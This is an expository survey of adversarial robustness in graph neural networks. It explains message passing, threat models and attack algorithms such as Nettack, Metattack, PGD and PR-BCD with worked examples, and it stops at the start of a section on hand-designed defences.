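# Adversarial robustness of graph neural networks and the search for robust architectures

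## What is a graph neural network, and what counts as an attack on it?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange money, or atoms that share bonds. For each item, or node, it computes a numerical representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. A classifier then uses that representation to predict something about the node, such as the topic of a paper. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including drug discovery, traffic forecasting, power systems and fraud detection.

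The reliance on neighbours is also a weakness, because someone who can alter a few edges may change a prediction, sometimes for a node they never touched. Suppose a payment company wants to find fraudulent accounts. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. The features record things like an account's age and usual payment size, and staff have marked a small number of accounts as honest or fraudulent. A fraudster has no access to the model, but he can send small payments to reputable accounts, and each new recipient adds an edge. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a variant in which a fraudster hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for another account he does not control.

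### From a graph to a prediction

Two matrices describe a graph with $n$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. In an undirected graph $A$ is symmetric, so each edge fills two entries. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. When the nodes are papers, each row often marks which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in that paper. A GNN with trainable weights $\theta$ is a function $f_\theta(A,X)$ that returns a probability $Z_{vc}$ for every node $v$ and class $c$.

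Most of the research on robustness concerns semi-supervised node classification, in which only a few nodes carry a label and the model must predict the others. Training looks for weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set $V_L$ of labelled nodes:

$$L = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,y_v}$$

Here $y_v$ is the true class of $v$. The loss is small when the model gives that class a high probability. Unlabelled nodes have no term in the sum, but their features and edges are still used to compute the loss because they are neighbours of labelled nodes.

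Almost all GNNs compute their representations by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives the general form. At layer $l$ each node $v$ has a representation $h_v^{(l)}$. One layer collects a message from every neighbour and then updates the node:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = U_l\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_l\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The message function $M_l$ computes one message per neighbour, and the update function $U_l$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's old representation. The sum does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and every node uses the same two functions, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. After $k$ layers, a node's representation depends on nodes up to $k$ steps away.

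The standard example, and the usual undefended model in robustness experiments, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the node representations at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. $W^{(l)}$ is a trainable weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so its own features are included in the average. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of node $i$ (its number of edges) plus one for the self-link. The formula gives neighbour $j$ of node $i$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$.

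For example, an account with two links has $\tilde{d}=3$ and gives its own features a weight of 1/3. It gives a neighbour with no other link a weight of $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, and a neighbour with eleven links a weight of 1/6. Suppose the account's owner then makes a payment that adds a link to an account that previously had one link. In this layer, the weight on the first account's own features drops to 1/4, which is less than the new neighbour's weight of about 0.29.

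### What the edges contribute

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. Citation networks have it because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, and a payment network may well show it if fraudsters deal mainly with honest victims. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) test attacks on both kinds of graph in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, but most of the evidence comes from homophilic citation graphs.

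A structure-blind baseline is an ordinary neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that classifies each node from its row of $X$ and ignores $A$. The table compares it with a GCN on the four graphs that recur in most experiments, to show how much the edges help classification. The figures for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling, and those for ogbn-arxiv come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger test graphs.

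| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 55.5% | 71.7% |

Using the edges raises accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora and by fewer than eight on PubMed. Kipf and Welling trained with only 20 labelled nodes per class, and a features-only classifier with more labels would probably narrow the gap.

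The baseline matters for robustness because no change to the edges can affect it. If an attack makes a GNN less accurate than the baseline, the model's owner would have done better to ignore the edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) found that small changes to the graph could make GNNs less accurate than a classifier that ignores all links. Changes to the features can still affect the baseline, since it depends on them entirely.

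All four datasets are citation networks. The task in ogbn-arxiv is to assign computer science preprints to 40 subject areas. Its standard split trains on papers published until 2017, validates on those from 2018 and tests on later ones. Its features are averaged word embeddings, which are lists of real numbers, so an attack that flips binary word entries cannot be applied to it directly. Published sizes for the smaller graphs vary with the preprocessing. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for CiteSeer, while Zügner and colleagues keep only the largest connected part of each graph, which leaves CiteSeer with 2,110 nodes. Many papers also use Cora-ML, a separate citation graph whose largest connected part has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Accuracies that two papers report on Cora may therefore not be comparable.

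Most experiments use small graphs, partly because attacks take a lot of computation. On the larger ogbn-arxiv graph, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three of their seven attacks within a 120-hour limit.

### Transductive and inductive learning

In transductive learning, the test nodes are already part of the training graph, and the model has their features and edges during training but not their labels. In inductive learning, the model must classify nodes that were absent during training, such as new accounts at a payment company. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were made for the transductive setting, and most work on robustness adopted that setting along with the datasets.

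That choice can make a defence look far better than it is. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) proves this with a deliberately trivial defence. The model stores the clean training graph and, at test time, classifies that copy instead of the tampered graph it receives. Its accuracy under any attack therefore equals its clean accuracy, even though it has learned nothing about resisting attacks. The trick fails in the inductive setting because the stored graph does not contain the new nodes.

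Real models can learn the same solution. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on attacked versions of Cora, using an earlier model's predictions on the clean graph as extra labels. The GNN's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack because the extra labels had leaked the clean graph into training, and the network had in effect memorised which features go with which label. Transductive testing alone does not protect an ordinary GCN in this way. *EvA* (2025), which repeats the warning about false robustness, reports that one gradient-based attack cut a GCN's transductive accuracy on Cora-ML to 79.5% at a budget of 1% and to 56.9% at 20%. Comparisons between defences in this setting can be misleading, since some defences may do better only because they have memorised the clean graph.

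### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can change, when they can change it, what they want to achieve and what they know. Comparing two robustness figures means little unless they were measured under the same threat model.

An attacker may add or delete edges, alter entries of $X$, or inject new nodes with their own features and edges. The fraudster would do this by making payments, editing a profile, or opening fake accounts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes an injection method that first adds isolated fake nodes and then links them to the graph one step at a time. Most research has focused on edge changes.

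A perturbation budget $\Delta$ limits the number of changes. With $A'$ and $X'$ for the perturbed matrices, Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

The second sum runs over pairs with $u<v$ so that each undirected edge counts once. Limiting the number of changes may still permit conspicuous ones, so they add further conditions: the distribution of node degrees must stay statistically close to the original, and a node may gain only features that plausibly occur together with those it already has.

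Gosch and colleagues point out a second problem with a budget for the whole graph, which is that an attacker could rewrite entire neighbourhoods. By their count, a 5% budget on Cora-ML permits 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 edges. (Given the 7,981 edges above, 798 appears to count each edge in both directions. The true number would then be about 400, still some seventy times the average degree.) They propose capping the changes at each node as well.

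The timing of the attack decides which mathematical problem the attacker faces. In an evasion attack the model has already learned from the clean graph, and its weights stay fixed. In the notation of Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, lightly adapted, an attacker who changes only edges solves

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\, y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A,X),\, y\right)$$

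where $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph within the budget and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ grows as the predictions get worse. A poisoning attack comes before training, so the weights themselves depend on the tampered graph:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),\, y\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A',X),\, y\right)$$

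The notation differs by only one prime, but the problem is much harder because each candidate graph implies a new training run, and the attacker has to predict its result. Exhaustive search is impractical for both problems. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each a possible edge to add or delete, so a budget of two changes allows about 6.7 trillion combinations. Practical attacks therefore look for approximate solutions, mostly using gradients.

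Evasion fits inductive learning, where a trained model is applied to new data, while poisoning fits transductive learning, where the owner trains on the available graph. Many papers nevertheless test evasion in the transductive setting, where memorising can improve a model's results.

A targeted attack (some papers say "local") aims to change the prediction for one chosen node, and a global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Zügner and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which alter the target's own edges or features, and influencer attacks, which manipulate only other nodes. The hijacked accounts are an example of an influencer attack. Such attacks work because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it.

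### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the data. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model. A black-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues use the term, lacks the labels too. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) instead uses "black-box" for an attacker who may obtain the graph and the labels, which Ngo and colleagues would class as gray-box.

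An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and use it to compute the changes. Zügner and colleagues use a two-layer GCN without its inner nonlinearity, which simplifies the model to $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$ and makes it easy to analyse. An attack computed on a surrogate and applied unchanged to the real model is called a transfer attack. How well it works depends on how similar the two models are. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, an attack that used a GCN as its surrogate was among the strongest against GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer, but it lost that advantage against GNNs of a different design.

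An adaptive attack takes the particular defence into account. If a defence deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, an adaptive attacker adds edges only between similar ones. Researchers disagree about how much such attacks matter. Ngo and colleagues regard full knowledge of the model as often unrealistic and leave attacks built to defeat a specific defence out of their benchmark. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that real adversaries rarely know everything, but argue that a non-adaptive attack only shows how well a defence suppresses a narrow set of changes. Transfer attacks may be the better guide to a payment company's likely losses, but a claim that a model is robust concerns the worst case, so Mujkanovic and colleagues' argument is hard to reject there.

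### Margins and bounds

Accuracy records only whether a prediction is right. The classification margin also records by how much. For a node $v$ with true class $y$, where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, it is

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \ne y} g(v)_c$$

If an honest account scores 0.8 for "honest" and 0.2 for "fraudulent", its margin is the difference, 0.6. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero, so nodes with small margins are usually the easiest targets.

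Researchers also use the margin to choose which nodes to attack. Zügner and colleagues chose the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty at random, and many later papers used the same method. Ngo and colleagues object that this method under-represents nodes with many edges. In their poisoning tests on homophilic graphs, attacks made undefended models misclassify such nodes in only 5 to 28% of cases, so an attack's success rate depends partly on which nodes are targeted.

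An attack result gives only an upper bound on robustness. If an attack with a budget of ten edges reduces a model's accuracy to 60%, the model's worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 60%, and it could be lower because a better attack may exist. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a given prediction, gives a lower bound. If certificates cover correct predictions for 40% of the test nodes, no attack within the budget can push accuracy below 40%. A weak attack leaves the upper bound too high, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

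## How do small changes to edges or features mislead the network?

To change a prediction, an attacker first has to work out which edges to change. The fraudster could pay thousands of different recipients, and the effect of each payment depends on the others. Attacks on image classifiers usually choose their changes using a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to each part of the input. An edge either exists or does not, so an attacker cannot change it slightly. Nettack, Metattack, projected gradient descent and PR-BCD get around this difficulty in different ways.

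### Nettack: testing single changes

Nettack is the targeted attack that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018. They compared the gradient for individual entries of $A$ with the change in loss that flipping the entry would really cause. The gradient was often a poor guide, and sometimes it even had the wrong sign. Nettack therefore calculates the real effect of each flip. That would take too long on an ordinary GNN, so it uses the linearised surrogate, $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The steps are:

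1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep its weights $W$ fixed from then on.
2. List every edge and feature entry that the attacker may flip without breaking the conditions on node degrees and word combinations.
3. For each entry on the list, calculate the target's scores as if that entry alone had changed.
4. Make the flip that helps the attacker most, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
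5. Use the altered graph against the real model, in a poisoning or an evasion attack.

The softmax does not affect which class comes first, so step 3 can leave it out. For a target $v_0$ with original class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat{A}^2XW\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

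This is the classification margin with its sign reversed. Once it is positive, the surrogate gets the target wrong.

Each test requires little computation because the surrogate is linear. Flipping an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters, and that row is zero except for nodes within two steps of the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time. The search is greedy, so it never undoes a flip and can miss two changes that do harm only in combination.

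In the original experiments, the budget was the target's degree plus two, and the real models trained on the altered graph. A GCN on Cora-ML classified 90% of the chosen targets correctly before the attack and 1% after it. When the attacker instead added random links to nodes of other classes, the GCN still classified 61% correctly. The changes also worked on models that differ from the surrogate. DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone, fell from 82% to 2%, and Column Networks, another message-passing model, fell from 84% to 17%. Influencer attacks were weaker. When the attacker controlled five of the target's neighbours, the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly.

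### Metattack: a gradient through training

Nettack uses the surrogate's old weights and does not calculate how training on the altered graph will change them, so it works only if the damage survives retraining. Metattack, a global poisoning attack that Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019, includes retraining in its calculation. It treats the adjacency matrix $A$ like a hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen before training, and calculates how the loss after training would change if each entry of $A$ changed slightly.

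Suppose the surrogate trains by gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big)$$

The graph enters every one of these steps, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $A$ too. The chain rule gives the gradient of the attacker's loss as

$$\nabla_A\, \ell_{\text{attack}} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}\right]$$

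The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, as in an evasion attack. The second is its effect through the weights, and computing it requires backpropagating through all the training steps (100 in the experiments). The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so he first trains a model on the clean graph and uses its predictions in their place.

The gradient describes fractional changes to edges, so Metattack uses it only to rank possible flips. It gives each node pair $(u,v)$ the score $g_{uv}(1-2A_{uv})$, where $g_{uv}$ is the gradient at that pair and $A_{uv}$ is its entry in the adjacency matrix. The factor $1-2A_{uv}$ is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry. Metattack flips the permitted pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats. A 5% budget on Cora-ML takes about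 400 rounds.

The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on graphs with 5% of their edges changed. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs. DICE is a simple baseline that uses all the true labels to delete random links within classes and add random links between them.

| Method | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
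| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient without the training term | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Metattack | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Without the training term, the gradient is almost useless here, so the extra computation is worthwhile. Metattack also does not need the whole graph. When Zügner and Günnemann computed the changes on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and then transferred them, a 10% budget still raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.2%.

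### Projected gradient descent: fractional edges

Metattack and Nettack choose flips one at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, optimise all the flips together by temporarily allowing fractions of an edge. Each pair of nodes gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 leaves the pair alone, 1 flips it completely, and 0.3 adds 30% of a missing edge or removes 30% of an existing one. The GCN formula accepts weighted edges, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every $s_i$.

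Each iteration takes a gradient step that makes the predictions worse. The total of the $s_i$ may then exceed the budget $\Delta$, so the next operation is a projection, which finds the closest point that meets the constraints. If $a$ is the vector after the gradient step, the projection is

$$s_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ a_i - \mu)\big)$$

with $\mu$ just large enough to bring the total down to $\Delta$, or zero if the total is already small enough. Suppose the budget is one edge and three candidates stand at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Their total is 1.7. Subtracting 0.25 from each and replacing the negative result with zero gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to one.

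The attacker must finally turn the fractional values $s_i$ into whole edge changes. Xu and colleagues treat each $s_i$ as the probability of flipping that pair, draw 20 random graphs and keep the most harmful one within the budget. With 5% of the edges changed, the error of a GCN with fixed weights rose from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on CiteSeer. Metattack raised it to 22.7% on Cora, but the comparison is a little unfair because Metattack is designed for models that are retrained after the attack. A greedy version without retraining, which Xu and colleagues consider a fairer comparison, raised the error to 25.2%.

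For models that do retrain, they alternate between updating the weights and updating the edges. This min-max version did about as well as Metattack. It produced an error rate of 30.8% on Cora, against Metattack's 29.6%, and at best 39.6% on CiteSeer, against 39.7%. They caution that the retrained weights may have been poor, which would account for some of the error.

### PR-BCD: random blocks of edges

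Projected gradient descent has to store a number for every pair of nodes. PubMed, with fewer than 20,000 nodes, already requires about 20 GB of memory, and for ogbn-arxiv the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this with projected randomised block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD. It works on a small random selection of pairs, called a block, and keeps changing the selection:

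1. Draw a block of $b$ random node pairs and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step, and project so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose probability is above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, drop the weakest pairs so that half the block is still replaced.
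4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the probabilities of those that remain.
5. Sample several graphs from the probabilities and return the most harmful.

Memory use now grows with the block size and not with the square of the number of nodes. On a large graph, the attack never examines most pairs. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv with blocks of a million pairs and 200 rounds of resampling, which covers at most 200 million of about 14 billion pairs, or 1.4%. Finding the best edges does not seem necessary, evidently because many different edges can do similar damage. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference on small graphs. It mattered more on large ones, where running the attack for longer could compensate for a smaller block.

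Geisler and colleagues also found that most earlier global attacks used their budgets poorly. These attacks maximised the average cross-entropy, which keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so on large graphs the loss often went up while accuracy stayed the same. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with $\tanh(-M_v)$, where $M_v$ is the margin computed from the model's scores before the softmax. This function is steepest where the margin is zero and almost flat far away from it, so the gradient is largest for nodes that are close to changing class. Losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

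On Cora-ML, changing 10% of the edges with PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%. Ordinary projected gradient descent had about the same effect, reducing it to 66.2%. Larger graphs were no safer. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about what an MLP achieves there. In targeted attacks with a budget of a quarter of the target node's degree, PR-BCD changed 38% of a GCN's predictions on Cora-ML and 92% on ogbn-arxiv.

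The original attack is an evasion attack, but *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) also adapts it to poisoning. Ngo and colleagues ran it both as a transfer attack from a GCN and as an adaptive attack on each defended model.

### Why a few neighbours can change the result

All four attacks exploit message passing. Suppose each node has a score, positive for "honest" and negative for "fraudulent", and a simplified layer replaces each node's score with the unweighted average of its own and its neighbours' scores.

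Take a node with a score of +1 and two neighbours at +1. The attacker adds neighbours with a score of −1. After three of them the average is

$$\frac{3 \times (+1) + 3 \times (-1)}{6} = 0$$

and after the fourth it is −1/7, so the prediction flips. The node's own features have not changed at all. A node with 20 neighbours at +1 reaches zero only after 21 additions and flips at the 22nd. In general a node with $d$ agreeing neighbours flips at change number $d+2$, and deleting one of the original links moves the total by the same amount as adding a hostile one. That happens to be the budget Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. It is enough to overturn a unanimous neighbourhood of any size.

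In their results, the GCN under attack correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five edges and 5% of those with more than 100. The difference is small because the attacker was allowed over 100 changes for the nodes with the most edges, so it doesn't show that well-connected nodes are as vulnerable as others. With the same budget for every node, the averaging example predicts a much larger gap.

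A GCN's weighted average helps the attacker further, because a neighbour with few links counts for more than one with many. Suppose the two original neighbours have three links each. If the attacker adds neighbours that end up with two links each, the node flips at the third addition instead of the fourth. If they end up with 15 links each, it flips at the sixth. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect such attacks, observes that Nettack tends to attach the target to nodes with few links, probably because of this weighting.

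These examples assume that every score is +1 or −1. In a real network some scores are much larger in magnitude, and a single neighbour can then change the sign of the mean. If a neighbour at −100 is added to three scores of +1, the mean falls to −24.25, while the median, the middle value after sorting, stays at +1. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the values that someone must corrupt to move it as far as they like. It is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ values and about one half for the median, the highest share possible. Some defences therefore replace the mean with a smooth version of the median. Geisler and colleagues prove that theirs, the Soft Median, also has a breakdown point of one half.

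However, a median only helps against extreme values. When all the scores are +1 or −1, it flips at the fourth hostile neighbour, just as the mean does. Geisler and colleagues themselves note that a good breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness. An attacker who can only change edges cannot create a neighbour with a score of −100 and has to choose from the existing nodes, although a large graph offers more extreme ones. An attacker who injects new nodes can design their features.

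### Which edges attackers choose

If the averaging explanation is right, a strong attack on a homophilic graph should mostly link nodes of different classes. Zügner and Günnemann checked this for Metattack on Cora-ML:

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Almost 87% of the changes either add an edge between nodes of different classes or remove one between nodes of the same class. Additions are far more common than deletions, unsurprisingly, because the graph is sparse. Cora-ML has nearly 500 missing edges for every existing one, so the attacker has many more ways to add a harmful edge than to remove a helpful one. Nodes of different classes usually also have different features, so several defences look for edges between dissimilar nodes.

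But the type of edge cannot fully explain the damage. DICE makes only the two favoured types of change, yet at the same budget it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for Metattack. Zügner and Günnemann searched for other patterns and found only a slight tendency for the added edges to join low-degree nodes that were further apart than average. They did not explain why these edges are so destructive.

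One likely reason is that the changes are spread too thinly. About 400 random changes among 2,810 nodes give each node 0.28 new or lost links on average, while in the averaging example even a node with two neighbours needs four. DICE therefore uses most of its budget on nodes whose predictions it does not change. The success of the tanh loss supports this explanation, since that loss mainly directs changes towards nodes with small margins.

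Poisoning also harms the weights a model learns, an effect that averaging at test time does not explain. Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. The weights learned from the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The weights learned from the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate on the clean graph. Most of the harm was therefore in the learned weights, and restoring the original edges after training would not have repaired it.

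Other researchers have stressed different parts of this account. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, describe one group that blames the weighted mean and another that blames an increase in "graph heterogeneity", presumably links between unlike nodes. The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker can give a node unlike neighbours, which do harm when the model averages over them. Wu and colleagues nevertheless consider the research on underlying mechanisms fragmented.

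Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, determines which links mislead the network. On a citation graph, a GCN learns that neighbours share a topic, so a link to a paper on another topic misleads it. On a payment network where fraudsters deal mostly with honest victims, a model may learn the opposite rule, and linking to an honest account could make an account look more suspicious. An attacker would need to imitate the typical neighbourhood of the target class. The finding that attackers connect nodes of different classes comes from a homophilic graph and need not hold on graphs without homophily.

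### How a changed feature spreads

Changes to features reach other nodes through the same averages. In Nettack's surrogate, the effect of changing feature $i$ of node $u$ on the target's scores for classes $c$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ has an exact formula:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial X_{ui}} = \big[\hat{A}^2\big]_{v_0u}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\big)$$

The factor in round brackets measures how strongly the feature favours the new class over the old one, and $[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}$ is the weight of node $u$'s features at the target after two layers of averaging.

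In a chain of four accounts, $x - v_0 - w - u$, with $v_0$ as the target, multiplying out the GCN weights gives a factor of 0.39 for the target itself, 0.34 for $x$, 0.22 for $w$ and 0.14 for $u$. So editing the profile of $u$, two steps away, has over a third of the effect of the same edit to the target's own profile. More layers let changes travel further, though depth also affects robustness in other ways.

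In Cora-ML papers about neural networks, Nettack most often changed the words "probabilistic", "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", which are typical of another class in the dataset, probabilistic models. Without its restriction on which words could appear together, it chose odd words such as "david", which a reader would notice more easily.

Changing edges affected the surrogate more than changing features. Combining the two had the strongest effect, with about three changes needed for a misclassification. Editing a feature alters one entry of $X$, whereas a new edge brings in all the new neighbour's features and part of what that node's own neighbours contribute, while reducing the weight of everything the target had before.

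### When the correct answer changes too

Treating a changed prediction as a failure of the model, as this section has so far, assumes that the correct answer stays the same. People can see that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a graph by looking at it. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that many permitted changes alter the correct class. A model that keeps its prediction after such a change is making a mistake, which they call over-robustness.

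Their definition compares the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that stands for the correct answer. Let $G$ be the clean graph and $G'$ the altered one, and suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree about a node on $G$. Then $G'$ is

- an adversarial example if $g(G') = g(G)$ but $f(G') \ne f(G)$
- an over-robust example if $g(G') \ne g(G)$ but $f(G') = f(G)$.

Real datasets lack a perfect reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, each equally likely to belong to either of two classes. A node's 21 features come from a normal distribution whose centre depends on its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, values chosen to resemble Cora. $K$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so a larger $K$ makes the features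 more informative. After training, they added one new node at a time, 1,000 times per graph, and attacked its edges. They repeated this on ten graphs for each value of $K$.

Because the probabilities are known, we can compute the most likely class for any node given all features and edges. This Bayes classifier serves as $g$. Each link to a member of a class multiplies the odds of that class by about 4.2, since $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. An average node has roughly three links to its own class and one to the other, so a few adversarial links can reverse the odds unless the features strongly favor the true class.

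The table shows the best possible accuracy with and without edges, followed by the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker added links to the other class.

| $K$ | Features only | Features and edges | 1 link added | 3 links added | Degree + 2 links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
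| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column corresponds to Nettack's budget. When most of the information is in the edges, an attacker with that budget can change the correct answer for almost every node.

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues linked the new node to members of the other class whose features were as similar to its own as possible. For the Bayes classifier, such a link counts as much as any other link to that class, but it barely affects a GNN, which averages features. The researchers counted how many changes could be made without altering each prediction, and what share of these came after the correct class had already changed. For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3%. Under Nettack, which picks more damaging links,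 it was 11.4%. All six GNN designs they tested were over-robust where the edges mattered, as was the structure-blind baseline, which ignores edges and so is inevitably over-robust there.

The share fell to 20.9% when they combined the GCN with label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges, without reducing accuracy. They also proved that a classifier need not sacrifice accuracy for robustness, as they define it, on a newly added node, because a Bayes-optimal classifier has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. The proof assumes that the available models include such a classifier, and whether common GNNs do is an open question.

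The evidence from real graphs is less direct. On Cora-ML, most of a GCN's predictions stayed the same after several times as many changes as the node had edges, and the median for nodes with a single edge was over ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most stable quarter of predictions, but they cannot confirm it without a reference classifier. The features of these nodes may be enough to determine their class.

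It is also unclear what "correct" means. In the simulation, a node's class is fixed before it gets any edges, so the attacker's links do not change it. They change which class is most likely for someone who believes the links arose naturally. A fraudster who makes ten payments to reputable accounts is still a fraudster, and a model that continues to flag him is right. The argument is more convincing when the edges reflect a real change, as in Gosch and colleagues' example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to remain undetected. The new activity is then the best evidence available, and a model that ignores it will miss the takeover. Which case applies depends on the application, and counting edges alone does not show which one it is.

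These percentages may overstate how much the problem affects comparisons between models. Under strong attacks on the artificial graphs, the models ranked the same whether or not the measurement accounted for changes in the correct class. Under weak attacks, the ranking could change considerably.

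## Which defences have been designed by hand?

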